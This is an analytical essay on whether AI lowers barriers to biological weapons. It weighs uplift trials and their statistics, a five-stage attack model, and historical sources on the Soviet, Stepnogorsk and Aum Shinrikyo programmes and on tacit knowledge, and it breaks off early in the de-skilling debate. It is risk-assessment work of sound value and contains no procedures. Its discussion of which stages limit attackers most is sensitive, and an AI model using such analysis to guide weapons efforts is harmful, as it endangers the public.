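# Judging the evidence on whether AI lowers barriers to biological weapons

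## The claim that AI lowers barriers, and the evidence offered for it

A biological weapon uses a disease-causing organism, or a toxin of the kind that living things make, to harm people, animals or crops. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, says in *Biological weapons* that such a weapon has two parts: a weaponised agent, meaning the organism or toxin in a usable form, and a delivery mechanism. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned these weapons since 1975, also treats the two separately. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, member states promise never to make or keep agents that have no peaceful justification and, separately, never to make or keep "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" for hostile use.

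The claim that artificial intelligence lowers barriers to biological weapons is the latest version of an older claim. A barrier is anything that stops or slows a person, group or state trying to obtain a usable weapon. This can be a lack of knowledge, skill, materials or organisation, or the need for secrecy. Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, traces the idea to the 1980s. Since then, she writes, commentators have credited one new technique after another, including DNA synthesis and the gene-editing method CRISPR, with putting biological weapons within reach of untrained people. The AI version concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Analysts at Harvard's Belfer Center call the lowering of barriers the most immediate misuse risk, because these models can help users search the literature, reason through procedures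 and make up for inexperience.

People who argue over whether AI lowers barriers to biological weapons draw on histories of state and terrorist weapons programmes, and on recent tests of AI models and the people who use them. The claim needs to be broken into its parts before either kind of evidence can settle it.

### From an intention to an attack

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) splits the path to an attack into five stages. Ideation is forming a plan, and acquisition is getting the agent and whatever else the plan needs. Production is making enough of the agent, weaponisation is adapting it for use as a weapon, and delivery is using it against a target.

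Someone who has made a pathogen therefore does not yet have a weapon. Each stage calls for different skills, and Ouagrham-Gormley notes that even the American and Soviet programmes had agents that failed partway through. In a rough table for an unskilled actor, Walsh rates the chance of success as high at ideation, medium at delivery, and low at the three stages between. Walsh labels these ratings as one author's judgement, so they are only a rough guide to where the difficulty may lie. Not every attack passes through all five stages. The Rajneesh followers who contaminated salad bars in the United States in 1984 did not need anything like a military delivery system.

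Much of the difficulty has to do with the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be written down and passed on as text, data or diagrams. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that come from practice or shared work and are hard to put into words, such as knowing how to swim. A Soviet plant in Kazakhstan received extensive written protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon from the institute that had designed it, but according to Ouagrham-Gormley, production still took five years. The designers had to come and work beside the plant's staff, and adapting the process to the site then took three more years. Some tacit knowledge is spread across a team, so no single member has all of it. A chatbot mostly supplies text, and whether it can replace any of the practice is in dispute.

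### Measuring help

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with AI than with other available resources. A chatbot that gives a correct answer provides no uplift if the user would have found that answer with a search engine ten minutes later.

Researchers compare groups of people working with and without AI, since the same person can't attempt a task for the first time twice. They assign people to the groups at random, so that any differences in talent and motivation are due to chance. The control group usually has access to the internet but not to AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review commissioned by governments, explains that legal and safety constraints keep researchers from testing real weapons work. They use harmless proxy tasks instead, such as procedures with low-risk organisms. Some studies are paper trials, in which people answer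 questions or write plans, and others are wet-lab trials, in which people carry out the physical work.

In an invented example, 50 people attempt a laboratory task with AI and 50 with the internet alone. Ten of the AI group finish, against five of the others, so AI seems to raise the success rate from 10% to 20%. With groups this small, chance could account for the whole difference. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of plausible true effects, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 studies. Here the range runs from roughly minus 4 to plus 24 percentage points, so the data are consistent with AI slightly lowering the success rate or more than tripling it. Because the range includes zero, the researchers would report a null result, meaning one that does not differ significantly from no effect.

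Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If AI doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial with 50 people in each group would detect the difference less than a third of the time. Reaching the usual target of 80% power would take about 200 people in each group. A null result from the smaller trial is therefore weak evidence that AI gives no help, though it counts against very large effects.

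### One sentence, many claims

Two publications seem to contradict each other but could both be right. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that information from the language models then public does not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and carry out an attack, compared with having the internet. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded that three models from 2024 could already guide motivated users towards such weapons. They held dialogues with the models and judged the guidance accurate, but this method has no comparison group using only the internet, so accurate guidance could provide no uplift or a great deal.

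Evidence can settle the claim that AI lowers barriers once the claim specifies the actor, the stage, the AI system and date, the point of comparison, the outcome, and the decision it should inform.

Claims that AI lowers barriers can refer to very different actors. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, describes a scale from one to five people without advanced training or a proper laboratory to world-class teams that probably have state backing. The cost estimates Righetti collects for state programmes range from about $30 million for South Africa's to $35 billion for the Soviet Union's. The stage of weapons development also matters, because help with planning may not help with production.

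AI systems change so fast that any record of a claim about them should include the date of the claim. Bengio and colleagues write that early uplift studies, most of which found small or no effects, went out of date quickly as models improved. The record should also include whether the model's safeguards were on, and whether the claim concerns a chatbot or a specialised tool that designs biological molecules.

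The internet is a less stable baseline for comparison than it seems, because search engines now return AI-written answers. A developer deciding whether to release another model may instead want to compare it with the models people can already download.

Outcomes range from test scores to deaths. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates a hazard (a model with relevant capabilities) from an event (the release of an agent) and a consequence (injury and death). Most tests measure the hazard, although public argument is mostly about the consequence.

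The decision a claim is meant to inform determines how strong the evidence has to be. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. That uncertainty was enough reason to add safeguards, but it would be far too little to support a claim that novices can now build these weapons.

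The table fills the slots for three invented claims.

| Slot | Novice in the laboratory | Expert making a plan | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Adults with little or no laboratory experience | Biologists with doctoral training in the relevant field | A government with its own scientists, money and secrecy |
| Stage | Production, through harmless proxy tasks | Ideation, and plans for the later stages | All stages, and the links between them |
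| AI system and date | A named chatbot from mid-2025, safeguards off | A named chatbot from late 2026, safeguards on | Any model the state can obtain in the next five years |
| Compared with | The internet only | The internet and the best earlier chatbot | The same programme with its present staff and software |
| Outcome | Share of people who finish every task in eight weeks | Scores from judges who do not know who had AI | Months saved, or a better chance of a working weapon |
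| Decision | Whether to let the public download the model | Which safeguards to add before release | Where to direct intelligence and inspections |

A wet-lab trial with enough participants can settle whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation, ran a wet-lab trial with 153 novices in 2025. Benchmarks score a model on a fixed set of questions or tasks and involve no novices, so even a high score leaves the question open. A clear success in the trial would still not test acquisition, weaponisation or delivery.

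A paper trial is the right way to test the expert claim, because the outcome is itself a document. But experts differ greatly from one another. A new postdoctoral researcher and a professor with 20 years of laboratory experience both qualify, and a few such professors in one group could hide any effect of AI. To address this, researchers can recruit more people, or have each expert do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare that expert's two results.

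No trial will settle the claim about a state programme, because nobody can assign governments at random. Bengio and colleagues also point out that data on how states use AI are often classified. The remaining evidence is intelligence reporting, archives that open decades late, and analogies with what held back earlier programmes and with how much time AI saves in lawful projects of similar complexity. The range of uncertainty is likely to stay wide for years, which is a reason to be suspicious of any narrow estimate.

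### Novices and experts

Novice uplift and expert uplift should be distinguished, because people confuse them without noticing. Here, a novice has little or no laboratory experience, and an expert has doctoral-level training in the relevant biology. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate over which group gains more from AI.

Novices have more to gain from AI because they start with so little knowledge, but they are also poorly equipped to benefit from it. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that someone without the background cannot tell when a model's instructions contain a serious error, while an expert can interpret the output better but must still check it in the laboratory. If so, AI could provide uplift to experts before novices, and repeated null results with novices would not rule out uplift for experts.

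However, people with less training are far more numerous. Righetti models attacks by lone actors and groups of up to five, and estimates what would happen if AI became a competent coach in both laboratory work and planning. In that scenario, the share of biologists with laboratory PhDs who could do the laboratory part rises from about 20% to 40%. Among people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, it rises from about 1% to 11%. There are roughly 150,000 of these PhD holders and 20 million of these graduates, so about 30,000 more PhD holders and 2 million more graduates could do the laboratory part. Hardly any of them would ever want to try, and Righetti assumes that the PhD holders are several times more likely to try than the graduates. All these figures are one researcher's estimates for a hypothetical AI system, but they show why a modest improvement among many weakly qualified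 people can matter as much as a large one among a few specialists.

### The attack as a chain

A plan that needs several steps to go right can fail at any of them. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) built a simple mathematical model of this in *Who Should We Fear More*. In the model, weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones, and an actor's chance of success at each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. Success at one step does not change the chance of success at the next, so the chance of completing the whole plan is the product of the chances at each step.

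If an attack did occur, under the model a powerful actor would be the most likely source, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. Suppose, for illustration, that a strong actor succeeds at each step with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.1, and that there are 1,000 weak actors for every strong one, all equally likely to try. Over five steps, the strong actor's chance of success is about 0.33, while each weak actor's is 0.00001, or 0.01 expected successes among all 1,000. With only two steps, the strong actor's chance is 0.64, but the weak actors now average ten successes in total. Sandberg and Nelson likewise found that weaker actors quickly overtake stronger ones as the probable source as the number of steps falls. An AI system that removed a step would therefore have a different effect from one that made a step easier. In 2024 Walsh judged that AI tools could not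 yet reliably replace a step, but that judgement needs to be checked again for each generation of models.

When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits the overall chance of success most. Take a single actor, again with invented probabilities: 0.9 for ideation, 0.4 for acquisition, 0.2 for production, 0.1 for weaponisation and 0.5 for delivery. The overall chance is their product, 0.0036, or about one in 280. If AI doubles the chance at production, from 0.2 to 0.4, the overall chance also doubles, to 0.0072. If AI instead raises ideation from 0.9 to 1, the overall chance rises by only 11%, to 0.004. In general, making a step certain divides the overall chance by that step's old probability, so it helps little where success was already likely. This is a good reason to ask how hard the demonstrated step was beforehand when judging any impressive demonstration.

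Small gains at every step also combine into a larger overall gain. Walsh illustrated this with data from a trial by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in which 50 people with a chatbot and the internet, and 50 with the internet alone, wrote answers to five tasks that roughly match the five stages. The trial found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Walsh treated the accuracy scores as probabilities of success, sampled from them 10,000 times, and multiplied across the five tasks. The overall chance of success was 0.005 without the chatbot and 0.017 with it, more than three times as high. Raising the chance at every step from about 0.35 to about 0.44 would give the same result. This is not evidence of a threefold increase in danger, because a score for a written answer is not a chance of success in the world, as Walsh acknowledges, and multiplication compounds luck in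 five noisy comparisons as much as it compounds a real effect.

All of this arithmetic assumes that the steps are independent, and real steps are unlikely to be. Suppose that ten of 100 actors have the skill for both production and weaponisation, and the other 90 have it for neither. The success rate at each step is 10%, so multiplying the two gives 1%, but the true rate for the pair is 10% because the same ten people pass both. If AI then gets ten of the unskilled actors through production, the success rate at that step doubles, but the number who finish stays the same because the newcomers all fail at weaponisation.

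The 11% result is just as easy to overturn. Suppose 90 of the 100 actors get through ideation, but five of the ten skilled people are among those who fail there, perhaps because they settle on a hopeless plan. Five actors can then complete the chain. If AI gets everyone through ideation, ten can, so help with a step that 90% already passed doubles the total. The average success rate at each step is therefore not enough to estimate AI's effect. The estimate also depends on who fails at each step, and whether the people AI helps at one step can pass the others.

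The main dispute in the field is between those who argue from historical programmes and those who argue from tests of AI. The first group, which includes Ouagrham-Gormley and contributors to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, looks at the whole chain. They note that well-funded states and determined terrorists struggled even when they had the information, and they conclude that tests of a single step exaggerate what AI changes. The second group looks at what current models can do. Brent and McKelvey argue that much supposedly tacit knowledge can be put into words, that models already do this, and that safety assessments that count on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. Both kinds of evidence are limited, because the historical programmes had no such AI and the AI tests have so far covered only parts of the chain.

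## Checking what historical sources on weapons programmes can establish

Analysts who argue from history use historical cases, meaning documented state or terrorist programmes, as evidence about present barriers. But these programmes were mostly secret, several broke international law, and the people who ran them had reasons to mislead, both at the time and afterwards. A reader therefore needs to know how anyone found out what happened before asking what a case implies about the present.

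### What each kind of source is good for

Declassified government records, where they exist, are the best source for dates, budgets and decisions. Historians can read most of the papers behind President Nixon's 1969 decision to end the American programme, but *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that all contemporary documents on the Soviet offensive programme are still secret. Historians do have Western intelligence reports on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes these as thin for the years before 1972, often dubious for the 1970s and only a little better for the 1980s.

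An authentic document can also be wrong. In the late 1960s the United States ran a deception campaign which falsely implied that it had a clandestine biological weapons programme, so an honest Soviet report from those years may describe a programme that never existed. Smithson notes in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that Soviet citizens falsified production records to cope with unrealistic targets, so figures from inside the Soviet system need similar care.

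Inspectors can check an account against buildings, equipment and samples. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors forced Iraq to admit that it had made biological agents and put them into weapons. In 1979, an accidental release of anthrax from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed about 70 people, and Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that international experts later disproved this explanation using autopsy samples that local pathologists had kept. The biologist Matthew Meselson sought permission to investigate from 1979 until 1992, as Brickley recounts in *Matthew Meselson*. A mistaken Western belief that the strain was deadlier than normal lasted 37 years.

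Inspection is limited because the same equipment can serve a vaccine plant or a weapons plant. Measuring it shows what a site could produce, which may be far more than the site ever produced. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) reports that Western experts estimated a very large wartime output for the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but that full-scale production never took place there.

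Interviews with former weapons scientists can cover what documents leave out, such as who had to help whom and what went wrong. But most witnesses saw only part of the work. Smithson, who interviewed more than 100 Soviet weapons scientists, describes four levels of access. Newcomers knew only their own research topic. Managers told scientists at the second level that the work was defensive, and only those at the third that it was offensive, so an honest witness could be wrong about the programme's purpose. Memories also change over 20 or 30 years, and translation can make accounts less precise. A Russian scientist who recalls that a product was "ready" may mean that it had passed a laboratory test, a factory trial or military acceptance, and the English version may not show which.

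A memoirist also chooses which questions to answer. Ken Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, ran the Stepnogorsk plant and rose to second-in-command of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that carried out much of the Soviet programme. He left for the United States in 1992. Few people who have spoken publicly held so senior a post, but he also had a case to argue. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he says he wrote the book to explain why people are wrong to doubt that anyone can make reliable biological weapons. Such an author is likely to dwell more on the programme's successes than on its muddles.

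Testimony from courts and prisons is subject to different pressures. Prosecutors ask about the crimes they can prove, and defendants try to shift the blame. A convict with an appeal pending may say whatever he thinks will help. The advantage of a trial is that the court can compel evidence and opposing lawyers can challenge it.

Later syntheses are a natural place to start because they compare all these sources. In *The History of Biological Weapons Use*, Carus (2015) re-examined the literature and found that some supposed uses of biological weapons never took place or have little evidence behind them. But syntheses that repeat the same defector's claim don't independently confirm it. Smithson's account of how the Soviet programme was organised, for example, cites Alibek's memoir in nearly every paragraph.

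### The Soviet programme

The Soviet programme matters most to the argument from history because it was the largest. It began in about 1928 and expanded greatly from about 1972, when the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons. President Yeltsin ordered its end in 1992. If a programme that large achieved little for the money spent, then know-how and organisation look like major barriers.

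The fullest account is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a history of some 900 pages that Leitenberg and Zilinskas published with Jens Kuhn in 2012. Over about ten years, they interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists and dozens of other people. They also used Communist Party papers and declassified American and British documents, but report learning far more from the interviews than from declassified official records. Russian law makes it a crime to reveal anything about the Soviet programme, its most important sites remain closed to outsiders, and Russian officials now deny that it existed.

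The scientists and administrators who have given interviews came from Biopreparat, the civilian arm of the Soviet programme. Zilinskas explains that Biopreparat's staff, even its managers, lacked the clearance to know about high-level decisions. They learned some of what they later told interviewers from military scientists, while working together or in relaxed moments. The history is therefore strongest on the civilian institutes and weakest on the leadership's aims. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish why the Soviet Union pursued biological weapons or whom it meant to attack.

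Specialists differ on how far this limit applies to Alibek. Smithson counts him among the few who could get information about the entire programme, while Zilinskas makes no exception for senior managers. The difference matters where the memoir and the later history disagree, as they do about missiles. Alibek described plans in the 1980s to arm SS-18 intercontinental missiles with biological agents. Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that no such system "was ever completed" and that "none was ever tested". Both accounts could be accurate, since the plans may not have been carried out, but a Biopreparat manager would have depended on what others told him about military deployment more than about any other subject. Bozheyeva and colleagues make the related claim that the Soviet Union stationed mobile missiles with biological warheads in the Arctic. Their only source is an interview with unnamed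 specialists in Kazakhstan, which is too weak to outweigh the ten years of research behind Leitenberg and Zilinskas's conclusion.

The memoir and the history agree that the programme existed, was very large and was illegal, and other evidence supports this without relying on Alibek's word. Another Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Yeltsin said publicly in 1992 that the programme had violated the treaty, and American officials later visited several of the sites.

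In a review in *Science & Global Security*, Carus (2014) calls the history the most detailed single account yet, but neither comprehensive nor definitive, and notes that its authors do not claim that it is either. He found nothing in it on the laboratories that served the intelligence agencies or on the Ministry of Agriculture's work, and large gaps for the decades just after the Second World War. The authors also found code names for programmes they could learn nothing more about.

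One of the biggest gaps in the sources concerns the weapons themselves. The authors could describe only two, and Carus finds it hard to believe that so massive a programme had such limited military capabilities. His disbelief is not evidence of hidden successes. But the sources are poorest on what the programme achieved, so they offer only weak support for the claim that the Soviet Union spent a fortune and achieved little.

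### *Barriers to Bioweapons* and the Stepnogorsk case

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the best-known argument from these histories in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), an article she followed with a book of the same name in 2014. She wanted to explain why access to information and materials had not been enough for weapons programmes to succeed. Her book compares the American and Soviet programmes with the smaller ones of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The research took more than a decade, including two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan, and drew on archives, published histories and interviews with former weapons scientists.

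For each programme, she examines how internal and external conditions affected people's ability to build up know-how and pass it on. The internal conditions include how managers organised the work and whether teams could learn from one another. The external ones include foreign help, money, location and the leaders' interest.

In *H-Diplo*, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) praised her interviews but questioned some of her inferences. The political scientist Jacques Hymans objected that she never clearly defines success in the book. She replied that she defines a working weapon in a footnote as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that test, the US and Soviet programmes succeeded, although the two countries' armed forces were dissatisfied, and the other three programmes failed.

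A lot depends on this definition. Hymans pointed out that South Africa's programme did its main job of supplying weapons for assassinations. He also noted that the Sverdlovsk leak might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the city, although by her account the Soviet anthrax weapon was still unfinished. She answered that the leak was an accident and that an agent alone is not a weapon. That is a fair answer about military programmes, but an army wants a predictable weapon that spares its own troops, and an attacker who only wants to kill many people may not care about either. Judging by the difficulties of military programmes may therefore overstate the barriers such an attacker faces.

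Alexander Montgomery, another of the reviewers, argued that the Soviet programme was too troubled to be a good test of whether genetic engineering can yield new weapons. The author under review maintains that two decades of such work produced none. Bad management could explain that, or successes may have gone unreported, because the military officers have never spoken about the programme except to deny it or its purpose.

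Another difficulty is that, with five programmes and about eight conditions that might have mattered, several explanations can fit equally well. Hymans suggested, for example, that the Soviet programme's sprawl, which she treats as a handicap, may have sheltered its scientists from interference, while those in Iraq's small programme had no such protection. She replied that political officials were present in every Soviet facility, and that the South African programme had complete freedom, which its director used to enrich himself.

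The Stepnogorsk case is more specific than this five-way comparison. By her account, the plant's staff had the protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon but still needed five years and in-person help from the designers. She adds in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that the final product differed from the original. If her explanation is right, the case is close to a natural experiment on how far written instructions can take trained people.

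Some of this has outside support. According to Bozheyeva and colleagues, construction at Stepnogorsk began in 1982 and Alibek took over at the end of 1983. Their main text says his team had its anthrax agent by 1988, while a note citing press accounts and a specialist study gives 1989. Either date is roughly five years after he took over. They also report, citing a Russian newspaper, that core specialists and equipment moved there from Sverdlovsk between 1984 and 1987. However, she says in her reply to Eden and colleagues that Stepnogorsk completed the production process in the early 1980s, when the plant was barely under construction. This may be a slip, but anyone relying on the case should settle the dates first.

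The cause of the delay is harder to confirm. She attributes it to missing tacit knowledge and the work of adapting a process to a new place. But Bozheyeva and colleagues describe much else going on in those years. Construction continued throughout, and the staff grew from 350 in 1984 to about 800 in 1991. The 1979 accident had curtailed the Sverdlovsk specialists' work at home, so they had a reason to move even if the protocols were adequate. Alibek's team was also developing an improved agent, which takes longer than copying an old one. This does not refute her account, but an outsider cannot tell how many of the five years were due to missing tacit knowledge.

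The sources are also less independent than they look. Bozheyeva and colleagues rely heavily on interviews at Kazakhstan's National Center for Biotechnology, whose director at the time had been Alibek's deputy at Stepnogorsk. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* also concludes that recipes, money and equipment are not enough, but it studies a former production facility in Kazakhstan, probably the one at Stepnogorsk. Kathleen Vogel, who has made similar arguments, is Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's closest collaborator, according to Eden and colleagues.

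Former weapons scientists have a stake in the answer too. In the 1990s the United States funded civilian work in Kazakhstan partly to keep them from selling their expertise abroad, a policy based on the assumption that the expertise was valuable. Such a scientist has reasons of both pride and income to say that nobody could have done the job from the documents alone, though he may still be right.

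Declassified documents may have helped Soviet engineers in at least one case. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a Soviet munition closely resembled an American one whose design the United States had declassified. If Soviet engineers copied it, they could presumably do so because they already had the skills to use the documents. Stepnogorsk is good evidence that trained people with documents and samples can still need years of work and help in person, but it doesn't show whether AI could replace some of that help.

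### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also had the most extensive biological weapons programme of any non-state group discovered so far, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Japanese investigators concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had caused casualties, and apparently nobody questioned the key members about biology in any detail for more than a decade. A team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, then interviewed former leaders in prison, some of them on death row. The team published its findings in 2011 and an expanded second edition, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues), in 2012. Much of what follows relies on Bleek's summary. He discloses that he worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, so he is not an independent check on it.

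By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in three other countries. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly tried to carry out biological attacks. As far as anyone knows, these attacks harmed no one, and the authorities did not realise that they had happened.

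Bleek thinks that several causes would each have been enough to stop the cult, and that it remains somewhat ambiguous which of them did. The problems with people and organisation are clear enough. The man in charge of the biological work lacked practical experience with bacteria. The cult's leader set priorities on a whim, and the group went from one ambitious weapons idea to another with little patience for technical difficulty. In 1990, when police arrested three leaders over a land purchase, members expected a raid and dismantled their facilities. The group lost more know-how when it moved operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security, as Eden and colleagues recount from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book.

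The cult's chemical programme is a useful comparison because it had the same leader, funds and need for secrecy, and it did kill people. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's explanation that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. But the two programmes had different staff, and the cult may simply have had better chemists than biologists.

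Prisoners' recollections of events some 15 to 20 years earlier need checking, and part of the story can be checked against physical samples. Police took these near a cult building after neighbours complained of a smell, but did not test them until after the subway attack. Later analysis of the samples supports the Danzig team's theory about where the cult got its material. Estimates of other matters, such as how much the cult produced, depend on what members said.

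Bleek advises caution in generalising from a group as unusual as Aum. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in her reply to Eden and colleagues, says that Aum's resources and stable surroundings made it operate more like a state than most terrorist groups do. A typical group has less money and less stability, so if Aum failed, most others probably would too. But Bleek also thinks that Aum's mistakes contributed as much to its failure as the inherent difficulty of the task, and a more careful group might make fewer. Aum's failure is therefore good evidence that money and a few people with scientific training are not enough, but much weaker evidence that a patient group with the right specialist would fail.

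### The cases missing from the record

These are all programmes that somebody found out about. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues cite a review of the unclassified evidence on the 44 states that have come under suspicion since 1915. It concluded that 18 probably never had a programme, three only considered one, and 23 had one or probably did. About four in ten suspicions were therefore probably wrong. The four states in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book make up less than a fifth of the 23.

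All three of the smaller programmes in the book failed by her definition, but that count alone cannot rule out a substantial chance of success. If programmes like these succeeded half the time, three failures in a row would still happen one time in eight. Case studies do offer more than a count, because a historian can trace how each failure came about.

Many failures probably never entered the record, because a few people who try for some months and give up leave no archive. Aum's biological work might also have stayed hidden if the sarin attack had not led to mass arrests. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes al-Qaeda's effort in Afghanistan as "mildly serious", badly carried out and fruitless. Analysts know the details largely from declassified documents. If many such failures are missing, the true success rate is lower than the known cases suggest, and the barriers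 are higher.

Undiscovered programmes would bias the record the other way. A stable state that built a weapon in secret and never used it might not appear in any history. Outsiders learned most about Iraq's programme after it lost a war, about the Soviet one as the state collapsed, about South Africa's after apartheid ended, and about Aum's after its leaders went to prison. The American programme is the exception, because the government closed it and released many of the papers. So historians know about covert programmes mainly from regimes and groups that failed, and these may have managed their scientists unusually badly. The finding that secrecy goes with bad management could partly reflect which programmes were discovered.

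Beliefs about difficulty also affect who tries. According to Eden and colleagues, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept warning how easy they were to make. Aum's leader concluded from his failures that they were not easy to make, and suspected that the Americans had issued such warnings to lure groups like his into wasting their time. A low number of past attempts may therefore partly reflect what people believed about the barriers, and those beliefs can change faster than the barriers do.

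Nobody can count the missing cases, but analysts can judge which kind matters more for a given actor. Among small groups, unrecorded failures probably outnumber hidden successes, because an attack that kills many people is hard to miss. Undiscovered programmes are the greater worry when the actor is a state.

### A checklist for grading a historical claim

A rough scale is enough. A claim deserves a high grade if different kinds of evidence support it, as they do for the existence of the Soviet programme. The five years at Stepnogorsk have some outside support and deserve a middling grade. A claim that depends on one circle of witnesses, or on one reading of what they said, deserves a low grade, and the claim that missing tacit knowledge caused most of the Stepnogorsk delay belongs there for now. These questions help to place other claims:

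- Is the claim about what existed, when it happened, what people achieved or why they failed? Causes are usually the hardest to establish.
- Who saw it happen, and how did they learn about the parts they did not see?
- What did the witnesses stand to gain from this version of events?
- How many separate witnesses or physical traces remain once repeated accounts count only once?
- Does "failure" mean that the programme produced no military weapon, could not cause mass casualties, or missed its own goal?
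- What else was happening that could have caused the same delay or failure?
- If the programme had succeeded, would anyone outside it know?

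## Deciding whether a historical barrier still holds when AI is available

A well-supported historical claim can still be a poor guide to the present. The staff at Stepnogorsk in the 1980s worked from paper documents and could not photograph a failed experiment and ask an AI model to explain it. That difference alone is not a reason to discard the case, because an AI model might not have saved them much time.

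A source deserves less weight when one of its premises has changed, but only to the extent that its conclusion depended on that premise. Its age is a bad test of whether its findings still apply. Suppose two studies from 1950 found that delivery drivers lost hours in unfamiliar towns and that drivers who had missed a night's sleep had more accidents. Satellite navigation has made the finding about unfamiliar towns almost worthless today, but it doesn't affect the finding about sleep.

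An analyst can test whether a historical lesson still holds by writing it out as an argument, premise by premise. For each premise, the analyst works out what an AI system would have to do to make it false, then looks for recent evidence that AI does this for the actor in question. An article published by the CIA calls for similar detail about new biotechnologies, including the knowledge, skills, conditions, resources and time people need to develop them and turn them into weapons, and how this applies to different actors.

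The usual lesson from the old programmes is that information was never the main obstacle, so a machine that supplies more of it will not bring many people much closer to a weapon. That lesson has five premises:

- Written instructions were not enough.
- People had to learn the skills by working side by side with someone who had them.
- Each new site had to adapt the methods it received.
- An organisation had to fit the stages together.
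- Secrecy got in the way of learning.

People who reject a premise may mean that it was never true, that AI has made it false, or that it is true of armies but irrelevant to a small attack. Only the second claim is about AI, and much of the argument over tacit knowledge is about the other two.

### Kinds of tacit knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologist Harry Collins later divided it into kinds. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, set out a version of his division for biology:

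- **Weak** tacit knowledge could be written down, but people have been unable or unwilling to do it, or have found it impractical.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is what the body can do. A learner gets it by trial and error, or by working under someone who has it.
- **Communal** tacit knowledge develops when experts from different fields work together, and it belongs to the group.

In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley tells a story from physics that shows how the kinds mix. Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire so good that Western colleagues suspected them of making the results up. After the Soviet Union broke up, a scientist from the Soviet group visited a British laboratory and showed how they had done it. They hung the sapphire from a greased thread. Western groups used animal grease, while the Soviet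 group ran the thread behind an ear or under the nose to pick up skin oil.

The trick fits in one sentence, so a language model could easily pass it on. But the British scientists needed about a year of experiments to match the Soviet results, partly because some people's skin is too dry and other people's is too oily. She adds that they kept trying because they had seen the method work. A learner whose only assurance comes from a chatbot might give up sooner, or might spend a year on a method that doesn't work.

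AI is most likely to supply weak tacit knowledge, because a model trained on a lot of text may have learned tips that no single manual contains. It can also describe a hand movement, but the learner still has to practise it. Communal knowledge would be harder to replace, because the AI would have to do some of what the colleagues did for one another.

These distinctions don't show which kinds of tacit knowledge an attacker needs. In *Bioweapons proliferation*, Kathleen Vogel used the example of scientists from a weapons facility in Kazakhstan to argue that existing ideas of tacit knowledge were not enough to assess the threat or design policy.

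### The de-skilling debate

De-skilling means that a technology reduces the skill its users need. Synthetic biology aims to make organisms easier to engineer, and in the 2000s leading figures in the field presented de-skilling as one of its main promises. Security analysts took the promise seriously. In 2009 the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye described the field as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge", and therefore as an assault on one of the main barriers to biological weapons.

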